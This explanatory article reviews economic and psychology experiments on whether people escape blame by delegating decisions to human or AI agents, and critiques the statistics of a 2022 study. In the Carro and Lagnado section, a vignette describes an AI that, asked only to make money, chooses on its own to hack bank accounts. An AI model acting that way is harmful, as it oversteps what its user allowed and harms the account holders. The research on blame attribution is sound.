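# Delegating to AI agents to escape blame and punishment

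## Why would handing a decision to someone else reduce punishment?

In delegation, one person, the delegator, hands a task or decision to an agent who carries it out. People delegate to save time or to use someone else's skill, but delegating a harmful decision can also change who takes the blame for it. Economists have studied this in laboratory experiments since the 2000s, at first with human agents. Software now makes many decisions that people used to make, so researchers have begun to ask whether using an artificial agent protects the delegator from blame in the same way.

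*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021 preprint; journal version 2022) opens with a dispute over German air fares. Air Berlin, Lufthansa's biggest competitor on domestic routes, went bankrupt and stopped flying in late October 2017. Passengers complained that Lufthansa's fares then shot up on some routes. Lufthansa denied changing its pricing methods and said its fully automated booking system was simply responding to a spike in demand (The Local, 2017). Andreas Mundt, the president of Germany's Federal Cartel Office, replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms."

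The cartel office decided in May 2018 not to open proceedings. It found that Lufthansa's tickets had cost 25 to 30 percent more on average after the bankruptcy, according to the Oman Observer's *No antitrust probe for Lufthansa over rising ticket prices*, but Mundt said the increase did not justify a case for market abuse. The decision did not settle whether the software was a good excuse. Mundt's view was about what companies should get away with, and Feier and colleagues set out to test whether people in fact blame a company less when its software caused the harm.

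Managers used human agents to avoid blame long before AI agents existed. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, give the example of consultancies that hire out temporary executives to firms in trouble. One consultancy advertised that an interim executive could make the unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leadership would start without facing resentment over them. Firms also hire these executives for their skill and experience, so it is hard to tell from real cases how much the wish to avoid blame matters. To rule out these other reasons for delegating, Bartling and Fischbacher designed an experiment in which the agent had no special skill or information.

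### Measuring blame with money

Blame is a judgment that someone is at fault, and it may or may not lead to punishment. A survey can ask about blame directly, but answering costs the respondent no money. Economists often let one participant, the evaluator, pay real money to reduce another participant's earnings, and they treat the size of the deduction as a measure of responsibility. Kraus (2026), in *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, states the underlying assumption that people punish others in proportion to how responsible they hold them. This assumption can fail, because an evaluator may blame someone but prefer to keep the money, or may take money from someone merely because that person ended up richer.

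The usual setting is the dictator game, in which one participant divides a sum of money and the recipients cannot refuse the division. Experiments on blame add a stage in which a recipient can pay to punish.

Most of these experiments also use the strategy method, which Feier and colleagues credit to a 1967 paper by the economist Reinhard Selten. Evaluators state in advance what they would do in every possible case, and the experimenters apply the answer for the case that occurs. This gives researchers judgments on even rare cases and lets them compare how the same person treats a delegator and someone who did the harm directly. The drawback is that evaluators respond to an unfair division before they have suffered one.

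### The Zurich experiment

Bartling and Fischbacher put students in Zurich in groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. The first player could choose a fair division of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave 9 points each to the first and second players and 1 point each to the other two. The first player could also delegate the choice to the second player, who then had to make it. The first two players both earned more from the unfair division, so a selfish delegator and a selfish agent would both prefer it.

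A random draw then made one of the two recipients the evaluator, who could give up one point to take away up to seven points in total from one or more players. After an unfair division, that point was the only one the evaluator had earned in the game, but many were willing to give it up. Evaluators took an average of 4.27 points from a first player who chose unfairly. When the first player delegated and the agent chose unfairly, evaluators took only 1.31 points from the delegator and 3.96 from the agent, although the recipients had lost just as much. Evaluators took almost no points after a fair division, whoever chose it.

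To find out whether people delegate in order to escape punishment, Bartling and Fischbacher also ran the game without the punishment stage. Only 17% of first players delegated in that version, compared with 56% when punishment was possible. The threat of punishment also reduced the share who chose unfairly themselves from 66% to 17%. Delegating was the most profitable choice when punishment was possible. Given how agents and evaluators behaved, a delegator could expect 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly. Those who delegated without the threat of punishment must have had another motive. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that some people want the larger payment without having to see themselves as the one who took it.

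The experiment also had three variants. In one, the first player could delegate only to a computerized die. In another, the first player could choose the fair option or delegate, but could not choose the unfair option directly. In the third, participants played the main game ten times in changing groups.

| Version of the game | Points taken from a first player who chose unfairly | Points taken from a delegator after an unfair result | Points taken from the second player after an unfair result |
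|---|---|---|---|
| Main version, human agent | 4.27 | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Die in place of the agent | 4.64 | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| First player cannot choose unfairly in person | not possible | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| Main version, ten rounds | 3.43 | 0.86 | 3.09 |

Evaluators in the ten-round version did not learn to see through the trick with experience. Punishment of delegators showed no upward trend, and delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

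Other changes to games of this kind can affect punishment more. Kraus repeated a later experiment by Bartling and others in which three people choose in turn between an equal and an unequal division. In the original experiment, participants most heavily punished the person whose choice settled the outcome. Kraus added a preselected option and a second way of assigning roles, and the 270 participants had a stronger motive to punish whoever first chose the unequal division. The exact split of punishment in the Zurich experiment may likewise depend on its design.

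### How much of the harm belongs to the delegator?

Theories of fairness based only on outcomes cannot explain the Zurich results, because the outcome was the same whether the first player delegated or not. Theories based on intentions do better, but they imply that a delegator deserves the same punishment whatever the agent does. But evaluators took 0.24 points from the delegator when the agent was fair and 1.31 when the agent was unfair.

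Bartling and Fischbacher propose measuring a player's responsibility by how much that player raised the probability of the unfair division. Before anyone moves, an observer has some belief about how likely that division is. Each move can raise or lower the probability, which reaches one if the unfair division results. A player's responsibility is then their share of the total increase. A player who lowered the probability bears none, and nobody bears any if the fair division results.

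Let α be the fraction of first players who choose unfairly, δ the fraction who delegate, and β the fraction of agents who choose unfairly. The probability of the unfair division at the start is then α + δβ. Delegation moves it to β, and an unfair choice by the agent moves it to 1. As long as delegation raises the probability, the shares are:

- delegator: (β − α − δβ) / (1 − α − δβ)
- agent: (1 − β) / (1 − α − δβ)

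The measure is meant to use the evaluators' beliefs about these fractions, but the observed frequencies can be used instead. Of the 36 first players in the main version, 6 chose unfairly and 20 delegated, and 8 of those 20 agents chose unfairly. The starting probability of an unfair choice was therefore 14 in 36, or 38.9%, and delegation raised it only to 40%. The measure thus assigns about 2% of the responsibility to the delegator and about 98% to the agent. Bartling and Fischbacher also asked a separate group of 32 people to guess how participants had behaved, and the average shares calculated from their guesses were also 2% and 98%.

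Actual punishment was less lopsided. Evaluators took 1.31 points from the delegator, about 25% of what they took from the two players together. Part of the gap probably has little to do with delegation. When the first player chose unfairly without delegating, evaluators still took 0.75 points from the second player, who had only received 9 points. If a delegator loses a similar amount just for being well off, only about half a point is punishment for delegating. Bartling and Fischbacher attribute the difference to the delegator's failure to secure the fair division when it was possible.

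Across the one-shot versions with punishment, the responsibility measure alone accounted for 42% of the variation in punishment. That was more than a measure of outcomes (21%), a measure of intentions (29%), or the product of those two (37%).

### Delegating to a die

The version with a die comes closest to delegating to a machine. Everyone knew that the die had a 40% chance of picking the unfair division, which was also the rate at which human agents had picked it. Evaluators took 4.64 points from a first player who chose the unfair division directly, and 2.98 from one who delegated to the die and got the unfair result. Delegating to the die reduced punishment much less than delegating to a human agent, which brought the first player's punishment down to 1.31 points.

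A natural explanation is that people want to punish someone who meant to do harm. A human agent can be that person but a die cannot, so when a die decides, they punish the delegator instead. The design also allows a second explanation, which the experiment cannot separate from the first. Evaluators had seven points to distribute at a fixed price, so any point they gave to a human agent could not go to the delegator. With the die, there was no second culprit to use up the points.

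The responsibility measure also has a problem here. Bartling and Fischbacher assume that only people can bear responsibility, so a delegator bears full responsibility if using the die makes harm more likely and none if it makes harm less likely. Their separate group of guessers split exactly in half on whether the die raised or lowered the probability, so the average responsibility was 0.50. But of the 20 first players who did not delegate in this version, 11 (55%) chose unfairly, compared with 40% for the die. Delegating therefore made the unfair division less likely on average. Based on these choices, the measure would assign the delegators no responsibility, yet evaluators still took nearly three points from them.

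### An agent who could not have done better

In both versions the agent or the die could have produced the fair division. Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman removed that possibility in an experiment at Santa Barbara, described in full in Oexl's *Three Essays on Incentives in Small Groups* (2012). Their first player could divide $20 fairly, divide it unfairly, or delegate to an agent who could choose only between two unfair divisions. The agent's choice determined which of the two recipients got $2 and which got nothing. Every evaluator could see that delegating ruled out a fair division.

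Delegating still reduced the first player's average punishment, from $2.58 for an unfair choice made in person to $1.92, while the powerless agent's rose from $0.95 to $1.72. Under the Zurich measure, the agent has no responsibility here, since the unfair result was certain before the agent moved. Delegating cut the first player's punishment by only about a quarter, compared with more than two thirds in Zurich.

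In a second version, the agent only pressed a button that started a random draw between the two unfair divisions. Delegation then hardly changed the agent's punishment, which was $1.06 without it and $1.20 with it, but the delegator's punishment still fell from $2.17 to $1.64. With only 32 evaluators, that drop is uncertain, and the two statistical tests Oexl reports give conflicting results on whether it could be due to chance. If the drop is real, a delegator can escape some of the blame without shifting it to anyone else.

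Oexl connects this to an experiment by Lucas Coffman (2011), in which acting through an intermediary reduced punishment even though evaluators could not punish the intermediary. On this account, people react less strongly to someone who does not deal with the victim directly. Inattention probably does not fully explain this. In a 2009 study by Paharia and colleagues, which Oexl cites, people excused indirect harm only when they saw the scenarios one at a time. The evaluators in Zurich and Santa Barbara answered for every case and still spared delegators.

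### What might change with a machine

Like the die, an artificial agent has no earnings to lose and, in most people's view, no intentions. If punishment depends on those features, evaluators will aim most of it at the delegator, and a machine will protect the delegator less than a person would. But software also works through a task and produces an answer. If evaluators treat that answer as a decision made by someone other than the delegator, a machine would protect the delegator about as well as a human agent. Feier and colleagues raise a stronger possibility, that people see a machine's failure as even further outside the delegator's control than a human agent's and excuse the delegator entirely.

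They also suggest that delegation may increase punishment, because handing a task with severe consequences for a third party to an unmonitored machine may look careless. Delegation to people can also increase punishment. In the dictator-game experiment *Shifting Blame?*, some decision makers had a spokesperson announce how they had divided the money. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more heavily for an unfair division that the spokesperson announced.

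The Zurich measure's prediction depends on whether evaluators count a machine's move as a person's or as chance. If they count it as chance, and using the machine does not make harm more likely, nobody is responsible for the harm under this measure.

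## What did Feier, Gogoll and Uhl test, and how strong is their result?

Feier and colleagues studied honest mistakes instead of the unfair division used in the Zurich experiment. Their participants solved puzzles, and a wrong answer could make another participant lose a bonus. Nobody gained from a wrong answer, so evaluators had no greed to punish. The evaluators had to decide how to treat a person whose decision had led to a failure, and whether it mattered that an agent had made the error.

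### The experiment step by step

The experiment took place at a large German university between February and May 2019. The 149 participants were 23 years old on average and earned about €13.50 each for a 45-minute session. They first had five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed a sequence of three patterns, and the participant had to pick the fourth from four alternatives. The right answer depended only on the circles in the patterns, so participants had to ignore the colors and the other symbols. Feier and colleagues chose a visual task because the experiment needed a machine that could plausibly make mistakes, and people doubt that a machine will fail at purely mathematical tasks. Participants got 4.2 of the ten puzzles wrong on average.

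Participants learned what kind of agent they could use only after completing the puzzles. A random draw let 76 of them delegate to another participant and 73 to an algorithm. Each then chose whether their own answers or the agent's would count for a third person, also a participant. The computer picked one of the ten answers at random, and the third person received a bonus only if it was correct. The answer could affect the delegator's own earnings only through the evaluation that followed.

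Feier and colleagues programmed the algorithm to make errors at the same rate as the people in the room, so that differences in skill would not affect the comparison. Before choosing, participants saw a chart of their potential agent's expected performance. The chart showed the other participants' results in the human group and the algorithm's errors over a series of trial runs in the machine group. The algorithm had no name, voice or humanlike picture, and nobody interacted with it directly. The human agent was almost as remote, because that person had already finished the puzzles and did nothing more when someone delegated to them. The agents in Zurich, by contrast, received the decision and then chose whether to harm the recipients.

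The third person was also the evaluator. Every participant played both parts, deciding for one stranger and evaluating the decision of another. Evaluators could raise or lower the delegator's payment by up to 40 ECU (€4). Under the strategy method, they entered an amount for each of four cases, shown in one on-screen table: success or failure when the delegator did the work, and success or failure when the delegator delegated it.

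Evaluators could not reward or punish the agent, so unlike evaluators in Zurich, they did not have to split a limited number of points between the delegator and the agent. But an evaluator who blamed the human agent had no way to punish them.

Evaluators also seem to have paid nothing to reward or punish. Feier and colleagues list the parts of a participant's payment: a fixed 40 ECU, the bonus if the answer that counted for them was correct, the reward or punishment from their own evaluator, a prize for guessing their own number of errors, and winnings from a lottery. They mention no charge for changing someone else's payment. Evaluators in Zurich had to give up a point to punish, and Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, charged evaluators one point for every three they removed. When evaluators pay nothing, the amounts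 they enter are weaker evidence of how strongly they feel.

### Rewards after success and failure

The table shows the average amounts, in ECU, that evaluators added to the delegator's payment. The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if delegation had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome and type of agent | Own work | Delegated | Difference | p-value |
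|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, human agent | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 | 0.559 |
| Failure, machine | 8.53 | 12.96 | 4.43 | 0.041 |
| Success, human agent | 20.28 | 20.94 | 0.66 | 0.720 |
| Success, machine | 23.78 | 27.00 | 3.22 | 0.106 |

Evaluators gave a reward on average in every group, even after failure. When Feier and colleagues write that punishment was lower after a machine failed, they mean that the average reward was larger, by 4.43 ECU or about 44 cents. Some evaluators did take money away, because the standard deviations after failure, about 22 to 27 ECU, are too large for everyone to have given a reward or left the payment alone. But the paper does not report how many did. The larger average in the machine group could come from fewer people taking money away, or from the same number doing so while others gave more.

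Feier and colleagues conclude that a machine agent protected delegators after a failure but a human agent did not. The result for human agents differs sharply from the Zurich result and from Coffman's 2011 experiment, where evaluators could not punish the intermediary either. This may be because people in those games were punishing selfishness, and in this study there was no selfishness for an agent to hide.

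### Who delegated?

In the group that could delegate to a machine, 41 of 73 participants did so (56.2%), compared with 35 of 76 (46.1%) in the group that could delegate to a human. The difference is not significant (p = 0.28). Feier and colleagues take this as a sign that participants did not exploit evaluators' leniency toward machine delegation, since participants who expected it should have delegated to a machine more often. But the groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from 6 percentage points fewer delegators with a machine to 26 points more, so the experiment cannot rule out that many people prefer to delegate to a machine.

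Participants' views of their own performance predicted delegation better. After the evaluations, they guessed how many errors they had made and won 50 ECU if they were exactly right. Each additional error a participant expected raised the odds of delegating by about half. Participants who avoided risk in a series of lottery choices also delegated more often, while the type of agent had no significant effect. Feier and colleagues conclude that people mostly delegated when they thought the agent would do better for the third person.

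They also describe participants' impressions of their own performance as realistic, which is a little generous. Each additional error raised a participant's guess of their own error count by only 0.4. The actual error count, the type of agent and attitudes to risk together explained only 27% of the variation in the guesses.

Delegating therefore meant something different here than in Zurich. A participant who suspected they had done badly could help the third person by delegating, and had nothing to gain from it except a better evaluation. Evaluators may have rewarded delegation because they saw it as considerate rather than because it shifted the blame.

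### The missing comparison

Feier and colleagues conjectured that people reward delegators differently for using artificial agents than for using human ones. Testing this requires comparing the machine group with the human group, but the tests they report compare delegating with doing the work oneself within each group. After failure, the difference in reward between the two was significant in the machine group but not in the human group, and they treat this contrast as confirmation of the conjecture.

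That inference is a well-known statistical error. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, describe the same mistake in a trial of an anti-aging cream. Wrinkles improved significantly among people who used the cream (p = 0.013) but not among those who used a placebo (p = 0.11), and the media reported that the cream worked. But the improvement did not differ significantly between the two groups. The non-significant result in the placebo group did not mean that people in it had failed to improve.

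Bland and Altman also calculate how often the error produces a false finding. If a treatment has the same effect in both groups, and each group's test has a probability P of detecting it, the chance that exactly one test is significant is 2P(1 − P). This reaches 50% when P is one half, whereas a valid test would be wrong only 5% of the time. They also simulated 10,000 trials with P at about 75% and no difference between the groups, and 37% of them gave one significant and one non-significant result.

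Feier and colleagues chose the sample size for their puzzle experiment so that each group's test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 ECU between own work and delegation. If delegating had earned people exactly 5 ECU extra in both groups, whatever the type of agent, then by the same formula about 32% of such experiments would still have produced one significant result and one non-significant one.

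P-values vary a great deal from one sample to the next, so the gap between these two may mean little. Andrew Gelman's blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives the example of two identical experiments with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Most researchers would dismiss the first result and call the second strong evidence, yet the two estimates are only 1.1 standard errors apart, which could easily be chance. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for people who write or review scientific papers, includes the mistake of treating such a gap as evidence of a real difference.

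### Testing machines against human agents

The calculations below use the means, standard deviations, group sizes and p-values in the paper to make the missing comparison, at least approximately. Feier and colleagues did not report these results.

After failure, delegating to a machine earned 4.43 ECU more than using one's own work, and delegating to a human earned 0.97 ECU more. The machine's advantage over the human agent is the difference between these two numbers, 3.46 ECU. To judge whether chance could produce it, one needs the standard error of each number, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample. In the paired tests that the paper uses, a p-value of 0.041 means that the difference is about 2.08 times its standard error, and a p-value of 0.559 means that it is about 0.59 times. The standard errors are therefore:

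- machine group: 4.43 / 2.08 ≈ 2.13 ECU
- human group: 0.97 / 0.59 ≈ 1.65 ECU

The two groups were made up of different people, so the standard error of the 3.46 ECU advantage is the square root of 2.13² + 1.65², or about 2.7 ECU. The advantage is 1.28 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.20. The difference between machines and human agents is therefore not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

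A simpler comparison leaves out people who did the task themselves and looks only at delegators whose agent failed. They received 12.96 ECU on average with a machine agent and 8.26 ECU with a human one. The difference of 4.70 ECU has a standard error of about 3.8 and a p-value of about 0.22.

This doesn't show that machines and human agents offer the same protection. The 95% confidence interval for the machine's advantage runs from about −1.9 to 8.8 ECU, so the true value could be zero or more than twice the estimate. The finding that human agents offer no protection is also uncertain, because its interval runs from about −2.3 to 4.3 ECU, and the upper end is almost as large as the effect Feier and colleagues found for machines.

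The experiment was too small to settle whether the machine has an advantage. Feier and colleagues used a pilot to plan for 73 people per group, which was enough to compare own work with delegation within a group. Comparing the effect of delegation across groups is harder, because the uncertainty from both groups adds up. Statisticians call this testing an interaction. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* reports that interactions are often modest in size. If the machine's true advantage were 3.46 ECU, an experiment this large would detect it only about one time in four. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 350 people per group. Leib and colleagues planned their sample around a direct comparison of AI and human advice, and had 633 evaluators judge both.

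The significant result in the machine group is also weak evidence, since it is a single p-value of 0.041 among four tests. Feier and colleagues compared delegation with own work once for each row of the table. If delegation had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance that at least one came out significant. The 19% is approximate because the same evaluators answered for both success and failure, so the tests are not fully independent.

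### Leniency about failure, or a liking for machines?

Even if evaluators treated machine delegators better, they may have been rewarding the decision to use the machine rather than excusing a failure. After a success, machine delegators also earned 3.22 ECU more than people who used their own work. Subtracting this from the 4.43 ECU advantage after failure leaves only about 1.2 ECU, or 12 cents, that is specific to failure.

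Failure reduced the delegator's average reward slightly more when the delegator had used a machine. With a machine, the reward fell from 27.00 ECU after success to 12.96 after failure, a drop of 14.04. With a human agent, it fell from 20.94 to 8.26, a drop of 12.68. People who had used a machine still ended up with more money after a failure because evaluators in the machine group had started from a higher reward.

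Evaluators in that group were also more generous to people who had not used the machine. They gave 3.50 ECU more than the human group did when those people succeeded and 1.24 ECU more when they failed. Some of this difference may be due to chance in how participants were split between the groups. People may also go easier on a choice they have just made themselves. Every evaluator had faced the same decision a few minutes earlier, and somewhat more of those in the machine group had delegated.

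### Explanations and limits

Feier and colleagues' main explanation is that the delegator lacks control over a machine, but this fits poorly with their own results for successful outcomes. If delegators don't control what the machine does, they should also get less credit when it succeeds, but those who delegated to a machine received the largest reward in the experiment. Feier and colleagues notice that delegators lost no credit and find this troubling, because a company could escape blame when its software fails and still take the credit when it works.

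They also suggest that the leniency comes from a "subtle behavioral tendency" rather than from ethical reflection. They reason that no evaluator judged both types of agents, so nobody deliberately treated them differently. In the 2021 preprint, Feier and colleagues add that, if this is right, evaluators have no ethical wish to let the delegator off. But evaluators in the machine group saw both options side by side, doing the task oneself and delegating it to the machine, and on average they entered a larger reward for delegating. They may have had a reason for this that they would stand by, but the researchers did not ask them.

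Feier, Gogoll and Uhl report the same numbers in the preprint and the journal version, but their claims are more careful in the journal version. In the preprint, they write that delegators could "successfully shift blame" to a machine, while the title of the journal version says only that artificial agents may help to evade punishment. They also explain in the journal version that they use punishment as a stand-in for blame and do not know what participants were thinking when they made their choices.

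Feier and colleagues also describe the experiment as exploratory, because there was little established theory to build on, and warn that a simple laboratory task limits the conclusions. A puzzle that is much harder or easier for people, or a machine with a name, a voice or a face, might change how evaluators treat the two kinds of agents. They deliberately left out such humanlike features, but think these could have a strong effect, partly because people are more willing to attribute guilt to an agent that seems to work as they do. They say that other researchers would have to replicate the result inside and outside the laboratory to rule out an artifact.

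The design still has strengths. Evaluators changed what real people were paid, which is better evidence than an answer about an imaginary case. The two types of agent had matching error rates, so evaluators had no reason to think choosing one was more careless than choosing the other. Feier and colleagues also put their data and code online, so anyone can replace the approximate test above with an exact one. They could also use the individual answers to check how many evaluators took money away, and whether those who had delegated were kinder to other delegators.

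These puzzles differ greatly from the company behavior that prompted the study. Feier and colleagues worry that firms could use algorithms to escape punishment, and they call for rules that hold firms liable. But passengers were angry at Lufthansa because they thought it was profiting from their lack of alternatives, whereas a delegator in this experiment earned nothing from a wrong answer. Evaluators who forgive a machine's mistake may be much less forgiving when the person who chose the machine gains from the harm.

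## Do later experiments find that AI protects its users, and do people use it for that?

No one seems to have directly replicated the 2022 experiment. Later researchers changed the task, the harm and the machine's role, and often asked a slightly different question. Some studied whether observers go easier on a person who used AI, and others studied whether and why people hand moral decisions to AI.

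### Selfish choices after AI advice

Leib and colleagues studied people who gained from the harm they did, unlike the delegators in 2022. Sixty decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points (£4) and keeping 60 and giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read a short text urging one option or the other. People wrote some of these texts, and the language model GPT-4 wrote others from comparable instructions. Then 633 evaluators learned which option the advice favored, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and what the decision-maker chose. They could spend up to 20 of their own 70 points on punishment.

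Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points to punish a selfish choice made without advice. They spent less when the decision-maker had followed selfish advice: 4.35 points if a person had written it and 4.33 if GPT-4 had. They spent the most when the decision-maker had ignored advice to be generous, at 6.21 points after human advice and 6.03 after AI advice. Selfish advice from AI therefore gave some protection to people who followed it, but no more than selfish advice from a person did.

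This experiment was large enough to make a big difference between AI and human advice unlikely. Compared with selfish human advice, selfish AI advice changed punishment by between −0.34 and +0.30 points (95% confidence interval). Human advice lowered punishment by 1.06 points, so AI advice could plausibly have protected people up to about a third better or worse.

Some of the leniency may have little to do with excuses, because some evaluators may dislike people who ignore advice. Evaluators punished selfish decision-makers 1.78 points less for following advice than for ignoring it, but they also punished generous ones 0.50 points less.

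Evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the advisor on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the advisor's). When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, they rated human advisors at 37.8 and AI advisors at 35.7. People who followed an AI kept slightly more of the responsibility, but evaluators did not punish them more. Leib and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. The two-point gap may be too small to affect what people will pay to punish. The responsibility question also made evaluators think about the advisor, while the punishment question concerned only the decision-maker.

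Every evaluator in this experiment judged both kinds of advice, which may have hidden a difference. If people are unthinkingly lenient toward those who use machines, as Feier and colleagues suspected, evaluators who see both AI and human advice may correct for this by trying to treat the two alike.

### Sharing a job with an AI

A person who works alongside an AI may be held more responsible for a mistake than one who works with another person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 300 to 600 participants each. Participants read about a two-member team that had made a harmful mistake with loan applications. The team paired a bank employee with either an AI or another person, and the story gave no reason to blame one member more than the other. Participants rated the employee's responsibility from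 0 to 100, and in some versions they imagined being the employee.

| Study and mistake | Person judged | Rating with AI teammate | Rating with human teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | Oneself | 47.81 | 40.81 | 7.00 |
| 2: irresponsible lending | Someone else | 65.59 | 51.42 | 14.17 |
| 2: filing error | Someone else | 64.96 | 53.83 | 11.13 |
| 3: irresponsible lending | Oneself | 58.85 | 48.49 | 10.36 |
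| 4: discrimination | Someone else | 64.10 | 55.08 | 9.02 |
| 4: discrimination | Oneself | 55.64 | 45.30 | 10.34 |

Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants thought the AI had less autonomy than a human teammate, and that this accounted for the effect better than beliefs about whether the AI had a mind. This almost reverses the explanation in the 2022 paper, where Feier and colleagues thought that people excuse a delegator who cannot control the machine. In the bank scenarios, people seem to have reasoned that a machine only works within limits that others set, so the employee must have been the one who could have acted differently.

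Both explanations could be right, because the two roles differ. A delegator in 2022 gave up the whole task and could not step in afterwards. The bank employee still worked alongside the AI and could presumably have questioned its output. Such an employee may be in what some researchers call the moral crumple zone, where a human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

The bank studies have weaknesses as evidence about punishment. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister them, all four used the same kind of workplace, and participants gave up nothing by rating someone harshly or leniently. Leib and colleagues' evaluators held followers of AI advice slightly more responsible but did not take more money from them, and nobody has tested whether a gap of ten points would affect the amount taken.

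### When an AI agent chooses the harmful method

Newer studies with AI agents suggest that how much people blame a user depends heavily on the user's instructions. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 British and American participants a story in which an AI hacked bank accounts for a user. When the user had told the AI to make money by hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only asked it to make money and the AI chose to hack, the ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference.

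The drop from 87 to 50 could partly reflect a difference in intent rather than protection by the AI, since only the user who asks for hacking intends a crime. The experiment also had no version in which the user gave the job to another person, but Carro and Lagnado compare their result with an earlier study in which both parties were people. Participants in that study usually saw the person who carried out the instruction as the main cause of the harm, whereas participants in the AI story picked the person who gave it. Someone who explicitly asks for the harm may therefore get less protection from an AI than from a human accomplice.

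In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the same AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Blame on a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, even though participants rated each party separately rather than dividing a fixed total.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors and divide 100% of the fault for an accidental harm among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again. The user's share rose noticeably in 48 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI. Much of this increase is arithmetic, because the remaining shares still had to add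 up to 100%. But in 16 of the 95 judgments that allowed the comparison, the user's share rose by clearly more than it would have if the AI's share had been split among the other parties in proportion to their original shares.

Evaluators in 2022 could not punish the machine either, but they did not have to place its share of the blame on someone else. They could take less money away or give a larger reward. A machine may protect its user better in that setting than in a court that has to divide the whole loss.

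### Why the results disagree

In one of these studies, the person being judged had followed advice. In another they had worked in a team, and in a third they had given an agent instructions. Only the 2022 experiment combined full delegation, an honest error and real money. The leniency it found toward machine users may occur only under those conditions, or it may be a chance result.

An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, points the other way. They reported in 2018 that people rewarded a delegator less for choosing a machine than for choosing a person, according to *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026). That experiment used a purely mathematical task instead of visual puzzles, which might explain the difference in rewards, but no experiment has compared the two tasks directly.

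### Escaping punishment and easing guilt

People can want to delegate a harmful decision to ease their guilt, even if nobody will ever punish or judge them for it. The 2022 experiment measured only how others treated the delegator, not how guilty the delegator felt, although Feier and colleagues wrote in their preprint's abstract that delegators could "rid themselves of guilt."

Bartling and Fischbacher compared games with and without punishment. The main experiments on delegation to AI did not make this comparison, and in most of them nobody could punish the delegator. They can show that people like to delegate to AI, and sometimes that delegating makes them behave worse, but they provide little evidence on whether people delegate because they fear punishment.

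### Who gives a moral choice to an AI?

Hüholt and Szech ran two experiments with 5,639 participants in total. Participants chose between two donations, one that would buy a mosquito net for one child and one that would buy vitamin A for seven children. They could also delegate the choice to another participant or to an AI, depending on their group. Neither donation affected their pay, and delegators never learned which one the agent had chosen. The researchers made the chosen donation for about one in ten participants.

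In the first experiment, 17% delegated when the agent was an AI and 6.75% when it was a person. In the second, which used representative samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Both gaps are close to the ten-point gap in the 2022 experiment, which may have been too small to confirm it. In a follow-up, Hüholt and Szech told some participants that the human agent had already decided and would not have to do anything more. Delegation to people stayed at about 11%, compared with 18.6% for AI, so politeness toward the human agent does not seem to explain the gap.

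Hüholt and Szech argue that people use AI to shed responsibility. To test this, their second experiment made the donation hypothetical for half of the participants, which should have made the choice less of a burden. Participants delegated to AI more often when the donation was real (29.7%) than when it was hypothetical (25.9%), but delegated to people less often (15.9% compared with 20.7%). Those who could use the AI also rated its moral abilities higher when the donation was real (2.81 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.63). There was no such change among those who could delegate only to a person. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people talk themselves into trusting the AI so that they can delegate without feeling bad.

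The researchers assigned participants at random, so the real stakes must have caused these differences, but it is less clear what the differences mean. Delegation to AI rose by less than four percentage points. The larger change was the fall in delegation to people, which Hüholt and Szech had not expected. Perhaps participants felt they should not leave a real donation to a stranger, whatever they thought of the AI.

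The reasons that delegators gave in the first experiment also fit poorly with a simple wish to avoid blame. Only 13 of the 68 people who delegated to the AI (19%) mentioned handing over responsibility, compared with 12 of the 27 who delegated to a person (44%). About 400 participants were offered each kind of agent, so roughly 3% of each group delegated and gave that reason. The AI's extra popularity came mostly from people who thought it would make a better decision. Thirty of the 68 who delegated to the AI gave that reason, compared with one of the 27 who delegated to a person.

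People may hide an unflattering motive or not recognize it. In the second experiment, delegators picked their reasons from a list, and chose responsibility more often when the donation was hypothetical. Hüholt and Szech suggest that the motive is easier to admit when nothing is at stake. Delegators also felt less responsible than people who decided for themselves, by 0.76 points on a five-point scale when the agent was human and by a further 0.24 when it was an AI. But people who felt less responsible to begin with may have been more willing to delegate.

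In the bank studies, by contrast, participants who imagined themselves as the employee took more responsibility for a mistake when their teammate was an AI than when it was a human. They rated themselves as less responsible than they rated someone else in the same position, but working with an AI did not increase this leniency. The gap was similar with either teammate, about 8 points with an AI and 10 with a human.

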